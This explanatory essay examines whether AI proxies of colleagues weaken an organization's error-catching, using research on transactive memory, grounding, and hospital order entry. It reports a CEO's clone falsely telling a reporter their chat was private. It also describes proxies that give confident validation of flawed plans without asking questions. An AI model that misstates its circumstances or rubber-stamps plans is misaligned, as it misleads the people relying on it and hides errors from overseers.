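# Whether AI proxies of colleagues weaken an organization's ability to catch errors

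## What is an AI proxy of a colleague, and how do organizations catch errors?

An AI proxy is an AI system, built from one person's records, that answers colleagues as that person would. Vendors and journalists also call it a digital twin, a clone, a replica or an AI double. The records are mostly by-products of office work. Andrew Bratt, of the law firm Gowling WLG, lists emails, instant messages, meeting transcripts, documents and performance data. The represented person is the colleague the proxy stands for, who may be in a meeting, on leave or no longer with the firm.

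Proxies raise questions of pay, consent and ownership that employment lawyers are already working on. They also affect how organizations avoid mistakes. When someone asks a colleague a question, the colleague often hesitates, asks why or objects, which can expose a mistake. A proxy may answer without challenging the question, and the organization could then lose one of its checks without anyone having decided to remove it. But people can ask a proxy at any hour and without embarrassment, so they may ask questions they now keep to themselves, which could bring to light some mistakes that nobody currently mentions.

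### What counts as a proxy

An AI proxy of a colleague is tied to one person, so its answer about a supplier contract is supposed to be the one a particular buyer in procurement would have given. A general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude answers from its general training and whatever the user gives it, and its replies aren't attributed to any colleague. An AI agent with a job title is closer to a new hire, because it fills a role that many different people could fill. In August 2026, for example, the Boston company CollectivIQ launched a product that assigns software agents to roles such as recruitment, project management or software engineering (Mitchell, 2026, *CollectivIQ launches AI workers for workplace roles*).

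A proxy can be wrong about the world, about the person it represents, or both. Fidelity is how closely its answers match those the person would give. A high-fidelity proxy can still be wrong about the world, because if an engineer is mistaken, a faithful proxy of that engineer repeats the mistake.

A small incident from 2025 shows both errors. *Executives love to clone themselves* (Axios, 2025) describes a reporter's chat with the clone of Dara Ladjevardian, who runs the cloning company Delphi. The reporter asked the clone whether Ladjevardian could read their conversation, and it replied that the conversation was private. Ladjevardian himself said that he could read it and that the discrepancy was probably due to a bug. The reporter discovered the mistake by asking both the clone and Ladjevardian.

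### How COLLEAGUE.SKILL builds one

COLLEAGUE.SKILL is an open-source program whose makers have described in detail how it works. Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, said he had developed it on a whim in under four hours. Jiang reported in *Colleague Skill* that it then went viral among young Chinese workers already anxious about their jobs. Zhou describes it as a tool for when a colleague has quit and left behind many neglected documents.

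*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the fuller account. A user first names the person, optionally adds a short profile, and then supplies source material. The program can import chats from Slack and the Chinese workplace apps Feishu and DingTalk, along with email archives, PDFs and screenshots. For a colleague, useful material includes design documents, code-review comments, decisions made in chat and notes on past incidents.

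The program then prompts a language model to sort this material into two tracks. The capability track covers the person's responsibilities, procedures, technical standards, review criteria and rules of thumb. The behaviour track covers how the person deals with others, including habits of expression, rules of interaction and a log of corrections. Each track becomes an editable text file. The program combines the two files into a "skill", a folder of instructions that an AI agent such as Claude Code or Codex can load when needed. A user can also load the capability file alone to get the colleague's review checklist without their manner.

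The underlying model reads the new text before it answers and is not retrained. HCAMag's *Digital twins are coming. Is HR ready?* describes another way to build a twin, which is to train a small language model on one person's meetings, calls, documents and presentations. The written package has a practical advantage for catching mistakes, because a colleague can open the file and see whether a given rule is in it.

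Zhou and colleagues expect the first version to be imperfect, so users correct it in ordinary language. One user might type "she would push back here", and another "he would not say that". When a comment is about the work itself, the program patches the relevant section of the capability file. If it concerns manner, the program records the scene, the wrong response and the right one. It archives the old version each time, and the user can roll back to it.

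The package can support a statement like "She would push back here" if the person's pushback left a trace in the records, or if a user who knows her well enough writes it in afterwards. That user may be someone other than the person represented. Zhou and colleagues warn that corrections can carry the editor's own bias, or "make contested traces appear more settled than they are". The capability track is meant to hold durable working methods, so a doubt that someone voiced once, in passing, would probably be left out.

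The paper claims to offer a package that people can inspect and correct. It does not claim that the package reproduces anyone or improves anyone's work. One question it leaves for later studies is whether a colleague's skill catches the same review issues as the expert it came from. This is the central question for error-catching, and the paper contains no data on it.

### Proxies in use and proxies on the way

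Circle issues a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold a steady value. Its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, used Claude to build a proxy of himself, which he calls the "Jeremy Allaire skill". He fed it his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. It began as a drafting aid, but by June 2026 he had opened it to more than 1,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). Staff can consult it, he said, "before they actually, you know, bring something to me".

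Bloor Research, a technology consultancy, has gone further by adopting twins across the company. Its chief analyst, Richard Skellett, built a text-based twin called Digital Richard, which became the template for the others. HCAMag reports that one analyst used a twin to manage a phased retirement, that another's twin covered her maternity leave without a temporary hire, and that the company now offers a twin to every new employee. Skellett's colleagues now rarely come to him directly and go to his twin instead. He considers it better than he is and can recall hardly any choice it made that he would dispute. Bloor also promotes the idea commercially, so this account comes from an interested party, though the change in whom colleagues approach is a simple observation.

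Allaire describes employees consulting his proxy before they see him, while at Bloor, by Skellett's account, people now largely consult the proxy instead of the person. Most of the worry about lost challenge concerns this second use, substitution, because an employee who consults the Allaire skill and then sees Allaire still gets whatever Allaire would have said. People do not always accept a substitute. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered his AI double for student meetings and found that students wanted to meet him. But students have paid for access to a professor, and an engineer with a deadline may be more willing to accept a proxy.

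Meta was in the early stages of developing a proxy of Mark Zuckerberg in April 2026, according to a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times as *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026). The proxy would be a photorealistic character that could talk with employees and give them feedback. The article relied on unnamed people familiar with the project, who said the training material included Zuckerberg's mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking on strategy, and that he was testing the character himself. Meta's separate "CEO agent" project is not a proxy, because the agent would assist Zuckerberg by fetching information rather than stand in for him.

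Meta has about 79,000 employees, according to The Next Web's *Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* (2026). Hardly any of them will ever ask Zuckerberg a question in person, so the appeal of an AI proxy is easy to see. Carr, in *Will AI Zuckerberg help employees feel more connected?*, interprets the goal as a chief executive "who can be present at scale". *Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* also mentions that Uber staff have built a clone of their own chief executive.

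Forecasts of how fast AI proxies will spread have varied. In *Arriving now the digital twin* (October 2025), the human-resources analyst Josh Bersin expected his firm to have replicas of all its key people within a year, and saw a large use for them in keeping the knowledge of people who leave. According to HCAMag, widespread deployment at most organizations is a couple of years away. None of these accounts measures whether firms with proxies make more or fewer mistakes.

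### How a mistake gets caught

Error-catching is the series of steps by which an organization stops a mistake before it does harm. Someone has to notice that something seems wrong, and that person, or someone they tell, has to raise it. Whoever has the power to act has to hear the concern and take it seriously enough to investigate. Then someone has to correct the plan, the document or the machine.

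Each link depends on the ones before it, so the chance of catching a given mistake is a product:

P(caught) = P(noticed) × P(raised, if noticed) × P(heard, if raised) × P(corrected, if heard)

If each of the four links works 90% of the time, the whole chain works about 66% of the time, and about a third of mistakes get through even though no single link looks weak. If one link drops to 50% and the others stay at 90%, the chain works about 36% of the time. A tool that strengthens one link can therefore leave the organization worse off if it weakens another by more. These numbers are only illustrative, and a real organization usually gets more than one chance to catch a mistake.

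### One question, asked twice

Suppose an engineer at an online shop wants to raise a timeout from 10 seconds to 30. The timeout is how long the payment service waits for the bank before it gives up. The colleague who wrote the service sits two desks away, so she asks him whether 30 seconds is safe.

He starts to say yes, because the wait was 30 seconds when he first built the system. Then he asks why she wants it. She says the bank is slow on Friday evenings and payments are failing. This reminds him that in the spring another team changed the checkout page to resend a payment if 15 seconds pass without a reply. With a 30-second wait, the page could send a slow payment twice and charge the customer double. She remembers the last time that happened, and leaves the setting alone until the other team can change the page.

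Now suppose he is on leave and she asks his proxy the same question. Its records include a two-year-old message in which he wrote that 30 seconds worked fine, but nothing about the change to the checkout page, which he heard about over lunch. The proxy replies in his usual friendly manner that 30 is fine and tells her how to set it. She changes the setting that afternoon.

The first difference between the exchanges is that the colleague noticed the problem. He asked a question back, and he knew a fact that nobody had written down. Only the unwritten fact is strictly unavailable to the proxy. Proxies can ask questions and object. When the reporter for The Straits Times article told the AI double of the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky that she wanted to sell peanut brittle to children, it argued that her real customers were their parents. A capability file could hold the rule "before any timeout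 change, ask what else retries", and a proxy with that rule might apply it on a day when the colleague was too tired to bother. Bloor Research's promotional brochure *Digital Me* (2026) promotes this consistency, calling a well-built twin "more consistent than you are on a bad day". In the timeout case, though, consistency would have been a disadvantage, because the colleague saved the customers' money by contradicting his own earlier advice.

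The case for the proxy is strongest when it comes to raising. If he is short-tempered, or if she has already interrupted him three times that morning, she may not ask him at all, but she loses nothing by asking the proxy. However, when she talks to him, he learns her plan, and he can still message her if he only thinks of the checkout page that evening. When she asks the proxy instead, he does not know she had a question unless somebody has set the system up to tell him.

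She took his warning seriously because she had lived through double charges with him, and she might take a warning from the proxy less seriously. But people may trust the proxy's reassurance too much. If she writes in the change request that he was happy with 30 seconds, the next reviewer has a reason to check less carefully, even though the claim is based on a message from two years ago.

The two versions also differ in how the error gets corrected. In the face-to-face version, the setting doesn't change, and both people learn about the clash with the checkout page. In the proxy version, customers complain and someone restores the old setting, but the proxy's file still has to be fixed separately. With a package like COLLEAGUE.SKILL's, a user has to realize that the answer came from the file and know what the colleague would have said instead. Until that happens, the next engineer who asks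 will also be told that 30 is fine.

How bad the proxy looks depends on what she would have done without it. With her colleague away, she might have guessed, and she could easily have picked 30 too. Or she might have asked the checkout team, who would have told her about the 15 seconds.

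## What happens to a group's knowledge of who knows what?

The engineer would need to know that the checkout team is responsible for resending payments before asking them about the timeout. People rarely write down facts like this. They learn them by working together and use them to decide whom to ask, whom to warn and whose word to take. In 1985 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and two colleagues proposed that this knowledge works as a kind of group memory, which they called transactive memory. Proxies could erode it even if all their answers were right, because people would have fewer of the conversations that build it.

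### A memory in several heads

A transactive memory system is a group's division of knowledge among its members, together with their shared sense of who knows what. Wegner, Erber and Raymond (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, illustrate it with a couple in a blackout. One partner doesn't know where the candles are but can find them by asking the other. This works because each partner has a rough picture of what the other knows, which Wegner and colleagues call a directory. They borrowed the term from computing, where machines can share their separate memories if each holds a short, current record of what the others contain.

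A group's directory of who knows what starts out crude, with people guessing what a stranger knows from things like age and sex. The guesses improve when two people agree who will look after what, as when one partner takes over the bills, or when they learn each other's strengths by talking. They also improve when someone notices who heard a piece of news first, spent longest on it or heard it last.

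Wegner (1995), in *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory*, separates three processes. Directory updating is learning who knows what. Information allocation is getting a new item to the member who should hold it. Retrieval coordination is working out how to find an item again, given who knows what. The engineer and her colleague did all three in a couple of minutes when they talked about the timeout. He told her about the checkout page, which is retrieval. She told him that the bank is slow on Friday evenings, which allocated a new fact about payments to the person who looks after them. Each also learned more about what the other knows and is doing, which is directory updating.

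Wegner and colleagues tested whether couples have such a system by trying to disrupt it. They recruited 59 student couples who had dated for at least three months. Some people stayed with their partner, and the researchers paired the others with a stranger of the opposite sex. Each pair studied 64 sentences from seven fields, such as food, history and television, and tried to memorize the underlined words without talking to each other. The researchers told some pairs which member was to be the expert in each field. Each person then worked alone to write down what they remembered, and a pair scored a point for each item that either member recalled.

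| Average items recalled per pair | No fields assigned | Fields assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Dating couples | 31.40 | 23.75 |
| Strangers | 27.64 | 30.14 |

The couples did better than the strangers when no fields were assigned, though Wegner and colleagues concede that this difference is "not particularly robust". When fields were assigned, the couples did clearly worse than the strangers, probably because they followed the new scheme some of the time and otherwise slipped back into their own habits. If the couples' advantage had come simply from being keener or having better memories, assigning fields should not have hurt them so much.

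A memory test on dating students is very different from office work, but the pattern suggests that proxies might help some teams and hurt others. A firm that tells everyone to take contract questions to a particular person's proxy is imposing a scheme. A team of near-strangers may gain from that, but a team that has spent years working out who handles what has more to lose, at least until it has learned the new arrangement.

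### Radios, and a missing member

Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, extended the idea from couples to work groups. They taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups of three and others alone. A week later, everyone worked in groups of three to recall the procedure and then build a radio. People who had trained together stayed in the same groups, while those who had trained alone joined new ones. The groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and made fewer assembly errors. Judges watched videotapes of the groups and rated how far members specialized in different parts of the job, how smoothly they worked together and how much they trusted one another's knowledge of radios.

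People who train together also get to know one another, so the result might have come from familiarity or team spirit. Moreland and other colleagues checked this in 1996 by giving separately trained groups a team-building exercise, and these groups still did worse than groups that had trained together. In 2000 Moreland and Myaskovsky came closer to isolating transactive memory. They gave people rankings of their group-mates' skills before the group started work, without letting the members talk to one another first. The rankings alone improved the groups' transactive memory and performance.

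This last experiment shows that people can get a useful directory from a piece of paper, so AI proxies might supply one too. But the experimenters had measured the skills they reported, and the task did not change between the ranking and the work. In an office, a directory has to be updated as people change projects and learn new things.

Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, review the research that followed and report a consistent link between transactive memory and group performance. Kyle Lewis, a management researcher, had turned the judges' three ratings into a questionnaire in 2003, and it became a standard way to look for a transactive memory system in real teams:

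- Specialization: members know different things.
- Credibility: members rely on what the others know.
- Coordination: members put their knowledge together smoothly.

Lewis and Herndon warn that these three are signs of a transactive memory system, not parts of it. A high score on just one is weak evidence that the system works. Researchers infer a working system when all three rise together, because in theory only a working system should cause that.

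In an office full of proxies, a team might score well on all three signs of transactive memory while its members knew less and less about one another. Quick answers from a colleague's proxy would make the work run more smoothly, and a proxy with a good record would encourage people to rely on that colleague's expertise. People who can query everyone's proxy can also specialize more narrowly. Anyone who wants to know how proxies affect transactive memory will therefore have to test people's knowledge of their colleagues directly, for example by asking them who is working on what and checking the answers.

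A strong transactive memory system also has drawbacks for catching errors. Lewis and Herndon cite an argument by Skilton and Dooley that people who work together repeatedly may exchange less information and settle too quickly on a poor solution. People rely on colleagues they find credible, which in practice often means not checking their work. If the payments expert is wrong about payments, a team with very settled views of who knows what may be slow to find out. Loosening old habits somewhat could help such a team, provided that people check more as a result.

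A 2007 experiment by Lewis and colleagues, summarized by Lewis and Herndon, comes closest to the case of a firm that keeps a proxy of someone who has left. Groups first developed a transactive memory system, and then each had one member replaced. They tended to keep the old division of knowledge, which no longer fit the current members, and their performance on an assembly task suffered. This was due more to errors in how members passed on and retrieved knowledge than to gaps in the knowledge itself. Groups coached to stop and reflect on what the group now knew did not have this problem, and they outperformed groups whose membership had not changed.

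A proxy of a departed colleague gives the team one more reason to keep its old division of expertise, because questions about that person's area still get answers. Nobody has to take over the area, and it isn't obvious who should be told new facts about it. The risk is that the team doesn't notice that the post is empty. The remedy from the experiment would take little effort. On the day the proxy goes live, the team could decide which current colleague now owns each part of the job.

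### What a question to a proxy leaves out

A proxy should be best at retrieval. It is available when the person is asleep and can search years of records in seconds. Bersin gives the example of asking, across his company of more than 45 people, who has been talking to a particular insurance client and what they last discussed. Wegner and colleagues describe this kind of access information, and few people could remember it for 45 colleagues.

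Allocation is more likely to suffer. When the engineer mentions the slow Friday evenings to a proxy, the fact may help the proxy answer that one question, but the person who looks after payments does not learn it. With a package like COLLEAGUE.SKILL's, it does not reach the files either unless someone adds it. Wegner and colleagues describe a similar lapse in couples whose division of memory has just changed, where each partner fails to store something because they expect the other to have it. The engineer could easily fail to write down the fact about Fridays because she feels she has already told the payments expert.

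A proxy differs most from the person in directory updating, because a conversation between two people updates both of their directories. The asker learns what the other person knows, and that person learns what the asker is doing. In a team of eight, each member has a picture of seven others, which makes 56 pictures to keep current. If the team asks 40 questions a week in person, its members get 80 chances to update one of those pictures, 40 for the askers and 40 for the people they ask. If 30 of the questions go to proxies instead, the people asked get only 10 chances a week to learn what their colleagues are doing. Asking the proxies more questions cannot raise that number.

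The people who lose those chances are the experts everyone wants to ask. They are also well placed to see that two teams' plans clash, if they hear about both. The colleague in the timeout example could connect the bank's slow evenings with the checkout page because someone had told him about each.

A proxy can still add to the asker's own directory of who knows what, but it may mislead, because it answers from records, which differ from what a person knows. Bersin's twin can draw on 15 years of his emails, which presumably include a good deal that he has forgotten. A colleague who consults the twin may think that Bersin remembers it all. An asker may also underestimate what a colleague knows. Because nobody wrote down what the payments expert heard over lunch, the engineer would have no reason to think he knew anything about the checkout page. A person can also show where their knowledge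 stops by saying "I haven't touched that since the spring, try Priya". A proxy can give such a reply if the records show that the person has moved on, but people do not always put in writing that they have stopped following something.

*The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (Meske, Hermanns and Brachten, 2026) provides some evidence on how AI fits into transactive memory. It draws on interviews, averaging 29 minutes, with 14 people who regularly use generative AI at work. The study covered general assistants, not proxies. Eleven interviewees used AI daily or almost daily, and interviewees often turned to it before asking a person.

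The interviewees had a fair idea of what the AI was good at, but the AI did not retain information about their expertise. An assistant could pick up someone's background during a chat, but "as soon as I go to a different chat, it's lost again", one man said. The assistants also took little initiative and seldom responded with a question or a different opinion. One interviewee said that colleagues who know his expertise, by contrast, "come to me on their own".

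Meske and colleagues' interviews with fourteen people about their own habits cannot show how common any of this is. The forgetting the interviewees complained of was a limitation of the products they used, and memory systems that keep a user's context between sessions already exist. A proxy may also start with some knowledge of the asker if its records include years of emails between the asker and the person it represents. But even if the proxy remembered every asker perfectly, that person would still know nothing about the engineer's plan.

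A proxy's lack of initiative may matter more for catching errors. A colleague who knows what someone is working on can warn them without being asked. A vendor could build a proxy that does the same, but it would need current information about both people's work and a way to judge what is worth an interruption.

Meske and colleagues also found a difference in trust that bears on credibility. Interviewees felt they had to verify facts from AI but generally took people's word, especially that of their seniors. One woman said of her supervisor that "he is much, much smarter than I am". A proxy of that supervisor is an AI system with his name on it. The interviews don't show whether she would check its answers as she checks an AI assistant's or accept them as she accepts his.

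AI does not always weaken a team's transactive memory. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, describe a study by Bienefeld and colleagues of intensive-care teams that had access to an AI diagnostic agent. Teams that used the agent as a source of knowledge came up with more new hypotheses, and their members spoke up more often, but only if the team was already performing well. Akgun and Toker found a broadly similar pattern in their own survey of 891 students in the United States and Türkiye. Experience with AI tools was associated with more critical thinking only through two habits, dividing the work sensibly with the tool and reworking what it produced. The survey relied on students' own reports at a single point in time, so it cannot show that the habits caused the critical thinking.

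In both studies the AI was an extra member of the system with knowledge of its own, and the doctors and nurses could still talk to one another. A proxy that people use before or alongside the person would fit that description quite well. If the proxy replaces the person, a conversation with it takes the place of one between two team members.

### Referrals and question logs

Defenders of proxies can reply that people already have a poor sense of who knows what. Sundaresan (2026), in *Hivemind*, argues that people stop keeping track of this as their workload grows, and that this is why transactive memory has not spread beyond small, stable teams. A firm full of proxies should therefore be compared with one where people's knowledge of their colleagues is incomplete.

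In the Hivemind system, each worker's AI agent keeps a memory of that person's AI-assisted work and can query the agents of colleagues who have agreed to connect. In Sundaresan's main example, Alice is stuck on a login problem. Her agent finds the reasoning Bob recorded when he solved the same problem three months earlier and gives her the answer with Bob's name attached. If Bob's agent has nothing on the subject, it can point her to someone Bob is connected to. The agents update their lists of one another's topics every day, so nobody has to maintain them by hand.

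Putting Bob's name on the answer restores only half of the update. Alice now knows that Bob has dealt with this problem, but Bob learns nothing about Alice because the system is designed to leave him undisturbed. Sundaresan acknowledges that the system automates only the directory. It does not send new knowledge to the people who ought to hold it or indicate how far to trust an expert. All nine test scenarios worked, including one in which Bob's agent referred Alice to a third colleague, Carol. The tests ran on a single machine with invented data and no real users, so they show that the software does what its designer intended, but not yet how it affects a workplace.

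A referral has an advantage over an answer because it gets two people talking. If a proxy replies "Priya runs the checkout page, ask her before you change this", the engineer and Priya both learn something, and the person the proxy represents still isn't interrupted. But the proxy has to recognize that the question concerns Priya. In the timeout case, nothing in the records connected the payment service with the checkout page's 15-second limit, so the proxy had no particular reason to refer the engineer to anyone. Sundaresan acknowledges the same limit in Hivemind, which cannot help when neither agent is able to recognize that a piece of knowledge is relevant.

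Other products try to keep the represented person informed. Viven, the company whose digital twins Bersin's firm uses and promotes, lets people see what others have been asking their twin. Bersin reports that many of his customer-success staff ask his twin for advice. He has learned something about his colleagues, so in Wegner's terms his directory has changed. But he concluded that, busy as he is, he doesn't "even need to get on the phone". The represented person can catch a mistake from such a log only by reading it in time and looking for problems.

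The payments expert might have done so if he had opened his log during his leave, since a question about raising the timeout to 30 seconds could well have made him think of the checkout page. But the engineer changed the setting the same afternoon, so a weekly summary would have reached him too late. The log might also have contained only her question. In conversation, he thought of the checkout page because she gave her reason for the change. Unless the proxy asks for reasons and records them, he would have to think of the page without that reminder.

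Researchers could test whether a log restores the lost update by randomly assigning similar teams to three arrangements. In the first, people would ask the person directly. In the second, they would ask a proxy without a log, and in the third, a proxy whose log the represented person can read. After a few months, the researchers would measure accuracy, or how correct people's beliefs about one another's expertise are, and sharedness, or how far members have the same picture of the whole system. Both measures come from *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* (Brandon and Hollingshead, 2004).

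Researchers would need to test the people represented by proxies separately, because a team average could hide their loss of knowledge about colleagues' work. They could ask the payments expert what the colleagues who consulted his proxy are working on. If he answers about as well as an expert whom people ask directly, the log of the proxy's conversations has restored that knowledge. If he does no better than experts without a log, it has not, however often he opens it.

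A person can know about a plan and still miss a mistake in it. The researchers could therefore plant harmless conflicts, such as a proposed setting that clashes with a change only the represented person has heard about, and count how often that person steps in before anyone acts on the proposal. They could also replace a member halfway through, as Lewis and colleagues did, and see which teams adjust their division of knowledge. A firm that already uses such logs could start more simply by checking what share of questions the represented person reads, how quickly they read them, and how often they then message the asker.

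Even a log that passed these tests would have drawbacks. An expert who carefully reads every question may save little time by not answering them. People may also stop asking a proxy their more embarrassing questions if they know the colleague it represents will read them. Sundaresan cites mixed evidence on workplace monitoring. In a study of military officers, close monitoring by supervisors reduced knowledge sharing, while in another study, monitoring meant to develop employees was associated with more sharing. Neither study concerned colleagues reading questions put to their own proxies. The comparison should therefore also count how many questions people ask with and without the log and, if they ask the proxy fewer with it, how many they take to a colleague instead.

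## What does a conversation catch that an answer misses?

The payments expert could have answered the engineer's question about the timeout with a yes or no, but gave her a more useful answer by asking why she wanted the change. People who take a question to a colleague often learn things they didn't ask about, and some of these help them catch mistakes.

### Five things people get from a colleague

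In *More Than an Answer*, Cross and Sproull (2004) studied how people get usable knowledge from others for short-term projects. They found that colleagues supply five things, and the table shows how each applies to the timeout case.

| What a colleague supplies | In the timeout case | Could a proxy supply it? | Does it catch mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions: facts and know-how | "You change it in this file" | Yes, if the records cover it | Mostly those the asker already suspects |
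| Referrals: pointers to people or databases | "Ask the checkout team" | Yes, if the records link the question to the right person | Often, because someone better informed gets involved |
| Problem reformulation: a different view of what the problem is | "The page that resends payments is the real trouble" | Sometimes | Yes, including those the asker does not suspect |
| Validation: confirmation that a plan is sound | "Yes, 30 is fine" | It can produce the words | Only if the answer could have been no |
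| Legitimation: backing that the asker can cite to others | "He's happy with it" | Only if others accept a proxy's word | No, and it can discourage further checks |

Reformulating the problem matters most here, because a person who is solving the wrong problem will not ask for help with the right one. Proxies can do some of this. The podcaster's AI double did it when it told a reporter that her real customers were the children's parents. That took only general knowledge, whereas the timeout case depended on a fact nobody had written down.

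A colleague's validation of a plan is useful to the extent that he would have rejected a bad one, so a proxy that approves nearly everything adds little. With legitimation, people who never heard the conversation also rely on the approval, so approval given without real scrutiny can do damage well beyond the person who asked for it.

Cross and Sproull also found that what people receive is predicted by the seeker's expertise and the relationship between seeker and source, as well as by the source's expertise. A commenter on AcaWiki's *More Than an Answer* page notes that the five components are correlated in the data, so a colleague who provides one tends to provide the others, and therefore doubts that the five are distinct. The correlation also suggests that someone who visits a colleague for a solution may get a reformulation without looking for one. A proxy can deliver the solution alone,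 and the asker would have no way of noticing what was missing.

### How two people establish that they understand each other

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share. The psychologist Herbert Clark and others described how speakers build it during a conversation, a process they called grounding. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) draw on this theory in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* and focus on three listener responses. An acknowledgment ("I see") signals that the speaker can continue. A follow-up question asks for more about something the listener has understood. A clarifying question prevents a possible misunderstanding, as when a student says she is the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor", and the teacher replies, "Oh, like a head girl?" Given the same remark, GPT-3.5 congratulated the student and said that leading a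 class is a big responsibility.

People question each other only until they understand each other well enough for their purpose. After that, they take a relevant reply as evidence of understanding. If a colleague answers a question without asking anything back, the asker concludes that the colleague understood it and saw nothing odd in it.

A direct answer can leave a false premise uncorrected. An engineer who asks an expert "Is 30 seconds safe?" is assuming that the wait affects only the payment service. If he just says "yes", she becomes more confident in that assumption because she now believes he shares it. Asking "Why do you want it?" makes her describe the situation behind the question. He can then compare her description with what he knows, and she may spot the problem herself while giving it.

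A direct answer should therefore be more reassuring when the other party readily asks questions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one question in five rests on a misunderstanding, and a colleague queries 60% of those and 5% of the rest. When he answers without a query, the chance of a hidden misunderstanding falls from 20% to about 10%. If a proxy queries 3% of all questions, whether or not they rest on a misunderstanding, the chance stays at 20% when it answers directly. It would therefore be a mistake to take as much reassurance from a proxy's direct answer as from a colleague's.

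Grounding doesn't catch every mistake, even between people. Two engineers can understand each other perfectly and both be wrong about the checkout page. A clarifying question catches a mistake only if someone in the conversation knows the missing fact or looks for it.

### What happened when hospitals moved orders onto screens

Hospitals provide the best-measured precedent for replacing conversation with records. In computerized order entry, a doctor types a prescription into a system that sends it to the pharmacy and the nurses. Previously, the doctor would have written it on paper and perhaps discussed it.

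*Some Unintended Consequences of Information Technology in Health Care* (Ash, Berg and Coiera, 2004) draws on qualitative studies in the United States, the Netherlands and Australia. It divides the errors that health care information systems encourage into those that arise when people enter or look up information and those that arise when they communicate and coordinate. Its explanation for the second group is close to grounding theory. Designers had treated communication as the transfer of information, but doctors and nurses who talk about an order also test whether it makes sense. A doctor who has entered an order into the system may also assume that the nurse now knows about it.

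In *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (2005), Koppel, Metlay and colleagues identified 22 ways in which the ordering system at a 750-bed teaching hospital made medication errors more likely. They used interviews, focus groups, observation and a survey of 261 junior doctors. Most of the 22 had little to do with lost conversation. Ten came from scattered data and computer systems that did not share information, and twelve came from screens and rules that did not fit the way people worked. For example, seeing all of one patient's drugs could take 20 screens, and 55% of the doctors reported difficulty telling which patient they were ordering for.

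One of the 22 closely resembles the proxy's mistake about the timeout. The system displayed drugs in the units the pharmacy stocked. If the usual dose was 20 or 30 milligrams but the pharmacy bought 10-milligram tablets, the screen showed 10, and some doctors ordered 10 as the usual or minimum dose. In the previous three months, 73% of the doctors had used the display to work out a low dose for a drug they did not often prescribe. The display was accurate about stock, but doctors read it as medical advice, much as the proxy treated an old message as current. If a doctor had asked a pharmacist the same question in person, the pharmacist would probably have realized that the doctor wanted a dose.

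People at this hospital kept talking to make up for the system's gaps. Only the pharmacy's computer gave warnings about drug interactions, so pharmacists phoned doctors to clarify questionable orders. These calls took time, and both sides said they caused tension. Many doctors also sought out nurses to ask when a patient had actually received a drug, because nurses often recorded doses hours late. The ordering system showed allergy warnings only after the doctor had placed an order, and doctors said this encouraged them to leave allergy checks to the pharmacists. Conversations can catch errors, but they can also give people a reason to stop checking for errors themselves.

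Other work gives some support to the worry about losing conversations between colleagues. *Rethinking the electronic health record through the quadruple aim* reports on ten large health technology projects in Quebec, where some staff felt isolated because they had less contact with colleagues and fewer informal "corridor" discussions. *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*, an analysis of 2,522 medication errors, lists orders that never reached the intended place among the most frequent problems. Someone who gives an order in person usually knows at once whether the other person has heard it.

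But computerized ordering also prevented many errors. Earlier studies that Koppel and colleagues cite found reductions of 17% to 81%. A later study of prescribers in Britain, *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, calls the overall reduction "uncontroversial", but adds that new kinds of error have appeared and that severe errors increased at some hospitals. Typed orders eliminated illegible handwriting, and the systems could guide doctors towards suitable choices. Koppel and colleagues did not compare their hospital with one that used paper, and they counted risks that staff reported, not injuries to patients. Their study therefore cannot show that the hospital would have been safer without the system.

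The hospital's new system changed how requests reached pharmacists, but pharmacists still reviewed every order and rejected about 4% of them. This makes the hospital example, sometimes cited in favour of proxies, closer to using a proxy before or alongside a colleague than to replacing the colleague.

### A trial that added structure to the talk

In a handoff, one doctor passes responsibility for patients to the next. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) describes a test of I-PASS, a method for improving handoffs, among trainee doctors at nine children's hospitals. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. The last step makes grounding part of the procedure by having the incoming doctor restate what they have heard and ask questions.

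The researchers compared 10,740 admissions before and after the change:

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable injuries from care | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Injuries that could not have been prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable injuries by 30%. The small difference in unpreventable injuries was not statistically significant, which makes it less likely that the later patients were less ill. Spoken handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient before and after, so the improvement did not require longer conversations.

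The trial does not show that the restatement produced the improvement, because hospitals introduced it together with a written handoff document, training workshops, observation of the doctors by senior staff, and a campaign to change the culture. The trial also had no randomized control group, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed. Still, the hospitals got this result when they improved the spoken exchange and the written record together, and a firm that installs proxies could try the same combination.

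### How often models ask

A proxy's conversational habits come partly from its underlying language model. Shaikh and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people using real online conversations in which one person taught, comforted or tried to persuade another. They gave the model each conversation up to a certain point and had it write the next message from the teacher, helper or persuader. Teachers asked a clarifying question in 3.8% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 did in 0.6%. In the emotional-support chats, helpers asked one in 3.1% of messages, and GPT-3.5 never did. Overall, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgment.

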